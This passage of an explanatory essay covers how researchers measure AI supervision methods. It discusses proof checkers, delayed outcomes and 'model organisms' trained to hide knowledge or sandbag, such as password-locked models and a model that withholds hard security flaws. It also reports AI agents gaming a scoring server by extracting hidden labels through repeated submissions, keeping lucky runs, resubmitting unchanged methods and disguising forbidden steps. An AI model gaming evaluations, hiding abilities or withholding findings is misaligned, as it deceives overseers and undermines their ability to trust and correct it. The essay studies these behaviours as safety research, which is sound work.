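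The best verified result on a single problem is also only a lower bound. After Lean accepted PSI's first proof, the same system improved the result twice. The final version guarantees an influence of at least about 1/*d*⁶ when the variance is constant, but it doesn't rule out a smaller power of *d*. That same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved, on the same day, Valiant's VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which says that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a certain function of a matrix. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved a higher lower bound on the circuit's size than OpenAI did, but both bounds are far below about 2ⁿ, the size of the best known construction. A team with only OpenAI's proof would have set the ceiling too low, and even with both proofs it wouldn't know the true value.

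Occasionally, someone proves what the ceiling is. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*^ω steps, where the exponent ω depends on the method. The school method has an exponent of 3, and Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent of about 2.81 in the late 1960s. Many experts expected the best possible exponent to be 2. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved on 6 October 2026 that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and seven weeks later that no lower exponent is. With the school method as the floor, Strassen's method scores 0.19 with a ceiling of 2 and 0.26 with the true ceiling of 9/4. The October result scores 0.75 with a ceiling of 2 and 1 with a ceiling of 9/4. In the seven weeks between the two proofs, people could verify the October result but could not tell whether its score was 0.75 or 1.

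### What the certificate leaves out

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. In the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, the words "however long the string is" are essential. If the formal version let the guaranteed influence shrink as the number of bits *n* grew, it would be easy to prove. The variance *v* is never more than a quarter of the sum of all the influences, so some bit always has an influence of at least 4*v*/*n*. Lean would accept that proof too, and anyone who looked only at the certificate would think the conjecture was settled.

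Reading a statement is usually much easier than reading its proof. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Nobody will read all of that, but a specialist could read the definitions and the final theorem. The physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, according to InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026).

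The difficulty grows when the goal is vague. Mathematicians agree on what a polynomial is, but nobody has a formal definition of "this system is not pursuing a hidden objective", so translating a claim like that would be the hard part.

A certificate also covers only one claim. A system may describe how it found an idea, which earlier work the idea rests on and how many attempts failed, but Lean checks none of this. A method that raises the number of accepted proofs from 5 to 20 has made the model better at producing proofs, or more willing to produce them, but it has not shown that the model is honest. A model gains nothing by submitting an invalid proof to Lean, so its behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave with a grader it could fool.

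### Outcomes that arrive later

Forecasts and predictions of laboratory results can be checked after a delay. Once enough outcomes are known, researchers can score the floor and the method, and train a ceiling model on earlier outcomes. This works even if no expert could have judged the predictions in advance, so the results are more informative than the consistency checks described earlier.

A perfect score is a poor ceiling for forecasts, because events depend partly on chance. Suppose every event in a test has either an 80% or a 20% chance of happening. A forecaster who always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, and one who knows the exact chances has an expected score of 0.16. A method that scores 0.20 has closed 0.05/0.25 = 0.20 of the gap to a perfect score of 0, but 0.05/0.09 = 0.56 of the gap to the best possible forecaster. Researchers would have to estimate the 0.16, because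 they can observe whether each event happened but not how likely it was.

People never observe some outcomes, because they act on only some of the answers. Suppose the supervisor and student in the running example predict whether molecules will bind to a target. They disagree on 28% of the molecules, and each predicts binding for half of those. The laboratory tests only the molecules that the student predicts will bind, so it settles 14 of the 28 points of disagreement. If the student is right on 10 of those 14 points, this half adds 6 points to the gain. The untested half could add anything from −14 to 14 points, so the total gain is between −8 and 20 points.

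Delay matters most when errors do serious harm. If a method fails disastrously in one decision out of 1,000, people need about 3,000 decisions with known outcomes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and they can expect three failures in that many decisions. If the first failure is irreversible, as it might be when a safety assessment wrongly clears a dangerous system, the score comes too late to inform the decision. Researchers can score the same method on low-stakes predictions first, but they have to assume that its performance carries over to high-stakes decisions.

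### Secrets that researchers plant

Researchers can avoid the wait by deciding in advance what the model will hide. They train a capable model to misstate or withhold something it knows, then see how much of that knowledge another method recovers. They call such models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory animals. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reason for building them, which is that the ground truth is often unknown when misalignment arises naturally.

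In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The training labels were correct when the prompt mentioned Alice, but contained a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

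The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested whether they could identify the correct answers to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's own labels set the floor at 0.53, and one trained on correct labels from Alice's prompts set the ceiling at 0.87. The best method scored 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap, or 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

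Those percentages are averages over the datasets, two of which would have badly distorted an ordinary average of PGRs. On questions about book authors, the floor and ceiling were both about 0.64, and individual PGRs ranged from −23.8 to 5.38. Mallen and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging the AUROCs before calculating the fraction.

One of their results is discouraging for label-free methods. CCS, a probing method, looks for a pattern in the activations that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions. When trained on all the questions, as its designers intended, it recovered 15%. Even then, the researchers needed correct labels to determine which class meant "true".

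Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid whole skills in a model by training it to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The floor is the model's performance without the password, and the ceiling is its performance with it. The methods under test have to recover the skills without knowing the password.

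Fine-tuning on good demonstrations brought the locked models close to the ceiling on code generation, mathematics and the MMLU exam questions, so their gap-closed scores would be close to 1. One demonstration often recovered most of the performance on tasks that required long answers, whereas MMLU took a few hundred. A large gap remained on the task of explaining mistakes in code. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning had made the ceiling model better than the demonstrations.

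Recovery was less complete without good demonstrations, which the target setting also lacks. Locked models trained on answers from the weaker Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below the ceiling. Rewarding correct answers, as one could with a proof checker, recovered most of the performance on coding. It often failed in mathematics, because a model that imitated a very weak one found too few correct solutions to learn from. A model trained against a perfectly reliable checker can therefore fall well short of what it could already do, so its performance may set the ceiling too low.

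### When the secret is harder to recover

A method looks better than it is when the planted secret is too easy to recover. *AuditBench* (2026) argues that models that confess freely are poor approximations of concealed misalignment. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, therefore built a model that resists several common methods of recovering what it knows.

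Its task is to find security flaws in code. A weaker model, standing in for the human overseer, finds 90.5% of the flaws in the easy group and 7.8% of those in the hard group. The planted behaviour is to report easy flaws and withhold hard ones. Before anyone tries to recover the secrets, the hardened model reports 92.5% of the easy flaws and none of the hard ones, although it identifies the hard ones in its private reasoning about as often as the original model does.

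Weak-to-strong training on the overseer's answers is one way to recover the hidden ability. The researchers gave each model the same two short training steps, then measured the share of hard flaws it reported.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with nothing planted | 71.2% | 23.5% |
| Password-locked model | 0.7% | 61.4% |
| Hardened model | 0.0% | 7.8% |

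If the ceiling is the original model's 71.2%, the password-locked model scores 60.7/70.5 = 0.86 and the hardened model scores 7.8/71.2 = 0.11. The task, training and starting model are the same for both, so the difference comes from how the researchers planted the secret.

The ceiling is debatable even here. The same training reduced the original model's result to 23.5%, presumably because it taught the model to imitate a weaker one. If the ceiling is set at 23.5%, as the result a model with no hidden knowledge would achieve after this training, the hardened model's score rises to 0.33 and the password-locked model's to about 2.7. The 71.2% ceiling is suited to measuring how much hidden knowledge the method recovered, while the 23.5% ceiling shows how much of the shortfall might come from the training itself.

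The low score is not a limit on all methods. The hardened model's resistance to weak-to-strong training breaks down soon after those two steps. Finke and colleagues also describe 2026 work by Ryd and others that recovered almost all the hidden performance of password-locked models using only a weak model as supervisor. Those models had no special resistance to recovery, which may explain the result as much as the method does.

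### Whether planted secrets resemble natural ones

Ordinary training might hide knowledge quite differently from a password lock. Greenblatt and colleagues give this as one of several reasons for caution: a password-locked model can follow one simple rule, while natural concealment might depend on context in more complicated ways. In a small experiment, they found that unlocking models trained with a lock from the start took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that acquired it through later fine-tuning.

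Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested more directly how much the planting method matters. They gave small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. In the most realistic version, they worked the quirk into the data for a stage of the model's normal post-training.

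They then searched for the quirks with tools that read a model's activations. One tool, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The figure was 10.8% for models with the quirk built into normal post-training and 16.3% for models that had learned it from another model's outputs. With most of the tools, the realistic version was usually among the hardest to detect, but no planting method's results predicted those of the others.

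These are detection rates for harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters, so they can't be used to correct a gap-closed score for hidden knowledge. But they suggest that the usual planting methods make the problem too easy. *How to train your model organism* (2026) responds to such concerns by testing whether a model organism's reasoning and activations look natural.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that already concealed information, rather than models with planted secrets. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent certain political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers selected 90 test questions from 960 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had generated, and compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts. Across ten answers to each question,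 one Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the facts before the researchers fine-tuned it on unrelated examples of honesty, and 73% afterward.

If the ceiling is all the facts, the score is 47/74 = 0.64. Removing the artificial secret made the experiment more realistic, but the ceiling is again only a stand-in for the true one, because the researchers took the facts from another model, GPT-4.1-mini, and did not know how many the Qwen model had learned. If it had learned only 90% of them, the ceiling would be 90% and the score would be 0.73. If it knew relevant facts that GPT-4.1-mini had not mentioned, the test would miss them.

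The floor also depended on which questions the researchers chose. They favored questions the model sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused, and they note that the opposite choice would have made the untreated models look much less honest.

Without a planted secret, it is also hard to know whether training has recovered an existing ability or taught a new one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that training on a single correct demonstration restored the performance of every model they had made underperform, but sometimes also improved models they had not made underperform.

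### The selection effect

Each setting reproduces part of the problem of supervising a superhuman model.

| Setting | Shared with the target setting | Missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proofs | The model finds answers that people could not | A grader that the model could deceive |
| Delayed outcomes | People must act before they know the answer | Questions whose answers never become known |
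| Planted secrets | The model knows more than it reports | Concealment that developed in ordinary training, and answers unknown to the experimenters |

Results from these settings may be unrepresentative because of the same features that make the settings possible to study, as with the experiments that hide known answers. Developers also have the best training signal on checkable tasks, because they can reward correct answers directly, so a model may be unusually capable and reliable on those tasks.

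A modest loss on tasks people can't check could outweigh a good result on tasks they can. Suppose people can check a tenth of a system's work and a method improves accuracy on that tenth by 12 points. This adds 1.2 points to the overall average. A loss of 1.4 points on the remaining nine-tenths would more than cancel that gain, and people could not detect the loss by checking.

The published successes are a selected sample. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, but a success rate also requires the number of problems attempted. Aaronson was surprised that the release did not include the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which he assumed OpenAI had tried. The best problems for a gap-closed score are therefore ones that researchers choose before they know which system can solve them.

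The hardened model shows how badly selection could mislead people if a model behaved differently on work they could check. An overseer who marked only the easy flaws would see the model report 92.5% of them, against 98.0% for the original model, and might reasonably attribute the difference to chance or a slight loss of ability. Marking ten thousand more easy flaws would not reveal that the model withholds all the hard ones. Finke and colleagues trained this behaviour deliberately, so it is not evidence that ordinary models behave this way, but it shows that a model can score highly on checkable work while withholding every flaw elsewhere.

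Researchers can reduce this risk by making it hard for the model to tell which answers they can check. For example, they could pay experts to spend weeks on a random sample of the hard cases and mix those cases with the rest. A model that withheld flaws it found in the hard cases would then fail on the sample. This works only for tasks on which the experts would have a trustworthy answer after those weeks, rather than a guess.

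## Gap scores optimised by AI agents and tested on production models

In two studies from 2026, Anthropic researchers and their collaborators had AI agents develop alignment methods and scored each method by how much of a gap it closed. The researchers withheld the correct answers from the agents, much as in the earlier experiments with weak supervisors. But the agents could try hundreds of methods and see a score for each, so they were likely to find ways of raising the score that had little to do with alignment.

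### Nine agents and a weak supervisor

In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported an attempt to automate research on weak-to-strong training. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a dataset marks as better. Half of the test used examples from the same datasets as the training data. The rest used two other collections to test the student on data unlike the training data (an out-of-distribution test).

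Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000.

The agents had some advantages in this comparison. They started with the researchers' code and could combine any ideas, and the 0.97 is the best result of a long search. Some of their techniques might also have raised the ceiling if applied to the model trained on correct answers. For example, one method with a PGR of 0.93 averages the predictions of 16 separately trained models.

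### How repeated scoring leaked the answers

The researchers removed all the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. An agent sent its predictions for the test questions to a server, which compared them with the hidden labels and returned only the PGR. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked.

Even a single score reveals something about the correct answers used to compute it. Suppose the test in the running example has 1,000 questions. Changing one prediction changes the accuracy by 0.1 points and the PGR by 0.005. The score rises if the new prediction is right and falls if it is wrong, so comparing the two scores reveals the answer to that question. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Five corrected answers would add only 0.025 to the PGR in this example, but enough submissions would reveal the whole answer key.

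Repeated scoring also lets an agent benefit from luck. Training runs that differ only in their random starting point produce slightly different models. In one extreme case, an agent trained many of these models, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. If 100 students each have a true accuracy of 72% and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 75.6% on 1,000 questions, which gives a PGR of 0.78 instead of 0.60. The effect is smaller for real students because they share many mistakes. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose a method, not to measure how well the chosen method performs.

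Limiting the number of submissions suppressed these tactics only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of research. With any more practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tactics.

Agents also found patterns in the data that predicted the answers without the weak supervisor. The mathematics task was to judge whether proposed solutions were correct, and the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In a similar task with code, an agent inferred which solutions came from the same model and which of these groups tended to be correct. Agents also ran the code on their own tests. The predictions were accurate and the server calculated the PGR correctly, but the score no longer measured how well weak labels bring out a strong model's abilities.

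The out-of-distribution test did not reliably expose these shortcuts. In both mathematics and code, high-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the unfamiliar examples. The unfamiliar mathematics problems came from a different competition, but the most common answer was probably still a good predictor of the correct one. Such a test can expose a shortcut only if the pattern it relies on does not hold in the new data.

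According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. They had chosen chat preferences as the main task because it was harder to exploit. Still, none of the researchers had predicted the agents' tactics, and new tactics kept appearing after they blocked the old ones, so it is hard to be sure that they found them all.

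### From small models to Claude Sonnet 4

A better test is to try the methods on tasks that the agents had not been optimising. The researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat task to mathematics and code. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgement before any training, and that judgement was much less accurate on code than on mathematics.

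The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure. The result improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic says this tested the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, the method tested was one that had scored 0.78 on the small models.

That method treats a weak label as fallible evidence of which reply is better. It asks the strong model the same question in several ways and estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of example. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the strong model's answers with these reliability estimates, and trains a student on the revised labels. The student's predictions help revise the labels again.

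Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A and is right 60% of the time. If the strong model gives reply B an 80% chance of being better, the revised chance is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = 0.73$$

and the method overrules the supervisor. If the strong model gives B only a 52% chance, the revised figure is 0.42 and the supervisor's choice stands.

Wen and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to preferences of the second kind, which were too weak in the production model to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because they asked only for a one-letter answer and did not let it reason first. This explanation is plausible but untested.

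They report the gain in points and not as a PGR, so it is unclear what share of the gap it closed.

### Ten alignment failures and a perfect ceiling

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner turned from weak supervision to bad behaviour. Teams of five agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten kinds of failure separately for up to 48 hours. To test a method, an agent used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks. The paper reports the share of "safety headroom closed" for each benchmark. The floor of this gap-closed score is the model's score before the agent's training, and the ceiling is the benchmark's maximum score of 1, so there is no weak supervisor or ceiling model.

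The overall score is the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero, so an agent can't score well by neglecting the hardest one.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom. The table gives results from an earlier version of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

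| Failure | What the model does | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its output | 60% |
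| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

These figures don't rank the failures by difficulty, because the models, benchmarks and floors all differ. The geometric mean also hides large differences between benchmarks. On sycophancy, the best method closed 67.7% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, so its geometric mean implies that it closed less than 10% on the third.

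Using a perfect score as the ceiling assumes that the model could reach one. But the models are small, and some of the benchmarks test ability as well as behaviour. For example, avoiding unsupported claims requires working out what the source supports. Chen and colleagues excluded benchmarks on which the original model scored below 0.05, since it might lack the necessary ability, but a model that scored higher could still lack some of the ability needed to reach 1.

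The measure also depends on correct grading. The researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. Even if a random sample of 25 contained no wrong labels, that would be compatible with an error rate of up to 11%. When the ceiling is fixed at a perfect score, such errors can hide part of a real gain.

A perfect safety score may not be desirable, because a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, the researchers rejected models that had become too reluctant to answer harmless questions. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the headroom, against 28.6% for those that passed. In another experiment, agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to avoid ten failures at once. On a modified score out of 100, the best acceptable model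 reached 21.61, while one that refused too often reached 48.02. If a helpful model can't get a perfect score, an acceptable method may have closed more of the attainable gap than its score suggests.

Methods that make a model safer can also make it less capable. In the main experiments, the researchers rejected methods that significantly lowered a model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. These tests were small, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as significant. All ten reported methods lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. None of the drops is significant alone, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in 1,000.

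### Whether the improvements carried over

For each failure, the researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents. On these held-out benchmarks, the top-scoring method beat the original model for all ten failures. The researchers then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. These results are much better evidence than the scores the agents optimised, although some held-out tests closely resembled the ones the agents had used. For power seeking, the held-out test consisted of new games from a benchmark the agents had already used.

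Using several benchmarks seems to have been important for detecting gains that did not carry over from one to another. When a team optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the other two in the suite.

The researchers also used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke the bad behaviour and talks to the model under test. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest. The reported methods did better than the original models on almost every failure.

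For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions in the benchmark rankings. The last row of the table shows gap-closed scores calculated from the audit ratings, with the original model's rating as the floor and a rating of 1 as the ceiling.

| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark headroom closed by the reported method | 82% | 79% |
| Audit rating of the original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
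| Rating with a method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Rating with a method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Rating with the reported method | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| **Audit gap closed by the reported method** | 28% | 86% |

The two reported methods have similar benchmark scores but very different audit scores. The first and last rows are not strictly comparable, because a rating from 1 to 10 isn't a percentage of correct answers. Ratings within each column are comparable, and moving from the middle of the benchmark ranking to the top hardly improved the audit result. The bottom-ranked method for deception closed some of the gap on the benchmark but left the model more deceptive in the audit than it was before training.

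Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations for the levelling-off. The benchmarks may be unable to produce further improvement, or the small models may already be about as safe as they can get. Improvement may also be continuing, but too slowly for a comparison of four methods to detect.

### Human researchers and cheating agents

The August study compared the agents with 28 people who had published research on at least one of the failures. The people submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

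The people could not test or revise their ideas, however, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so the researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison. The choice of average can also exaggerate the difference. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the first figure averages the best results from several runs and the second averages individual ideas. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

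The agents had fewer opportunities to cheat than in April. They submitted trained models instead of predictions, and they never saw the test questions, so they could not discover an answer by changing one prediction. Two other Claude models reviewed the records of all 1,601 attempts, and the researchers excluded the 39 (2.4%) that involved cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent imitated a benchmark in the training data or disguised a forbidden step. None of the reported methods came from the excluded attempts.

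The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the reviewers detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not do so.

### A trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The researchers then had one production-grade model align another. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not invent new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution, which used about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

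If the released model were the ceiling, the result would be about 65/72 = 0.90. This is approximate because both percentages combine scores for ten failures. The 0.90 compares the agent with Anthropic's existing training, while the 65% shows how far the model remained from an ideal result on this audit.

Unlike in the Sonnet 4 trial, the agent searched for a solution on the production model itself, so the result doesn't establish that methods found on small models would transfer to large ones. The agent was also optimising the Petri score, so Petri could not serve as the independent check it had been for the small models. Chen and colleagues add that the finding covers only these ten failures, and that they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

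### The step from the score to alignment

Bowkis and colleagues, writing between the two studies, cite the April one as an example of agents optimising a metric that people designed. Their main concern is what people conclude from the metric. Nobody can safely test an advanced system in a high-stakes situation, so researchers use proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal about the system's alignment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people make systematic errors in this judgement. An agent that raises PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 has improved the proxy, but someone still has to judge what the improvement reveals about alignment.

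More results won't necessarily correct the error. Suppose ten studies each produce a result that is three times as likely if a system is safe as if it is not. If the odds start even and the studies are independent, the odds of safety rise to about 59,000 to 1. If all ten depend on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are 3 to 1, or a 25% chance that the system is unsafe. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be especially prone to this kind of overlap, because the agents share training data and often the same weights. In the August study, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, ran the audits and judged the results.

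Researchers in other fields can often correct mistaken judgements by trying things out. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of an AI trained to make money. Its developers could start with a virtual trading account, move to a real one and eventually let the AI run a company. Each step is riskier but gives more direct feedback, and the developers can probably survive a failure. Alignment may have no such sequence of steps, because the most direct test would be to deploy a superintelligence that might be misaligned.

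The Anthropic researchers accept part of this argument. Chen and colleagues originally wrote that, unlike in the tasks that worry Bowkis, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version refers instead to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance, and limits its conclusions to failures that people can already measure. The new wording is more accurate because people choose the benchmarks and decide what a good result implies.

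Wen and colleagues' first argument for automation is that the time people spend on well-specified problems takes them away from vaguer ones that need human judgement more. Agents can take over the well-specified problems even if they are no use for the vaguer ones.

They also hope that work on gradable tasks will eventually help with ungradable ones. Anthropic suggests that if agents discovered a weak-to-strong method that worked across many domains, researchers could use it to train agents for fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. Jan Leike, a co-author of the April study, sets a more modest goal in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike argues that people only need to build a trustworthy automated researcher about as good as they are, which could then work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Leike also concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard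 fuzzy tasks in 2025, although much of its research on scalable oversight was about them.

Both sides therefore agree that agents can improve a measurable score and that the score is a proxy, but they disagree about what would justify relying on a method when nobody can measure the result. Under Anthropic's plan, once a method has succeeded on enough tasks with answer keys, researchers must conclude that it will also work on tasks without them, which is itself an inference from proxy to target. Bowkis and colleagues would want either to understand generalisation well enough to predict the outcome or to have a better way to evaluate the fuzzy task itself.

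They also disagree about human review. Leike expects people to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher because alignment research is their own field. Bowkis and colleagues think this expertise may not be enough, because training an agent to satisfy expert reviewers tends to leave the mistakes those reviewers miss.

The two studies give mixed evidence on whether optimised methods transfer to other tasks. In the April study, one of the best methods improved results on mathematics but worsened them on code, even though both tasks were gradable. In the August study, optimising for several benchmarks together produced methods that also worked on held-out tests, so better proxies can make transfer more likely. In both studies, the researchers needed correct answers or a judge model to find out whether the methods had transferred.

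Bowkis and colleagues propose studying the disputed judgement directly, using finished research projects that are too recent to be in an agent's training data. People and agents would draw conclusions from the early evidence, and researchers would compare these with the known results. This could measure how often such judgements are wrong, at least on questions that later research settled.
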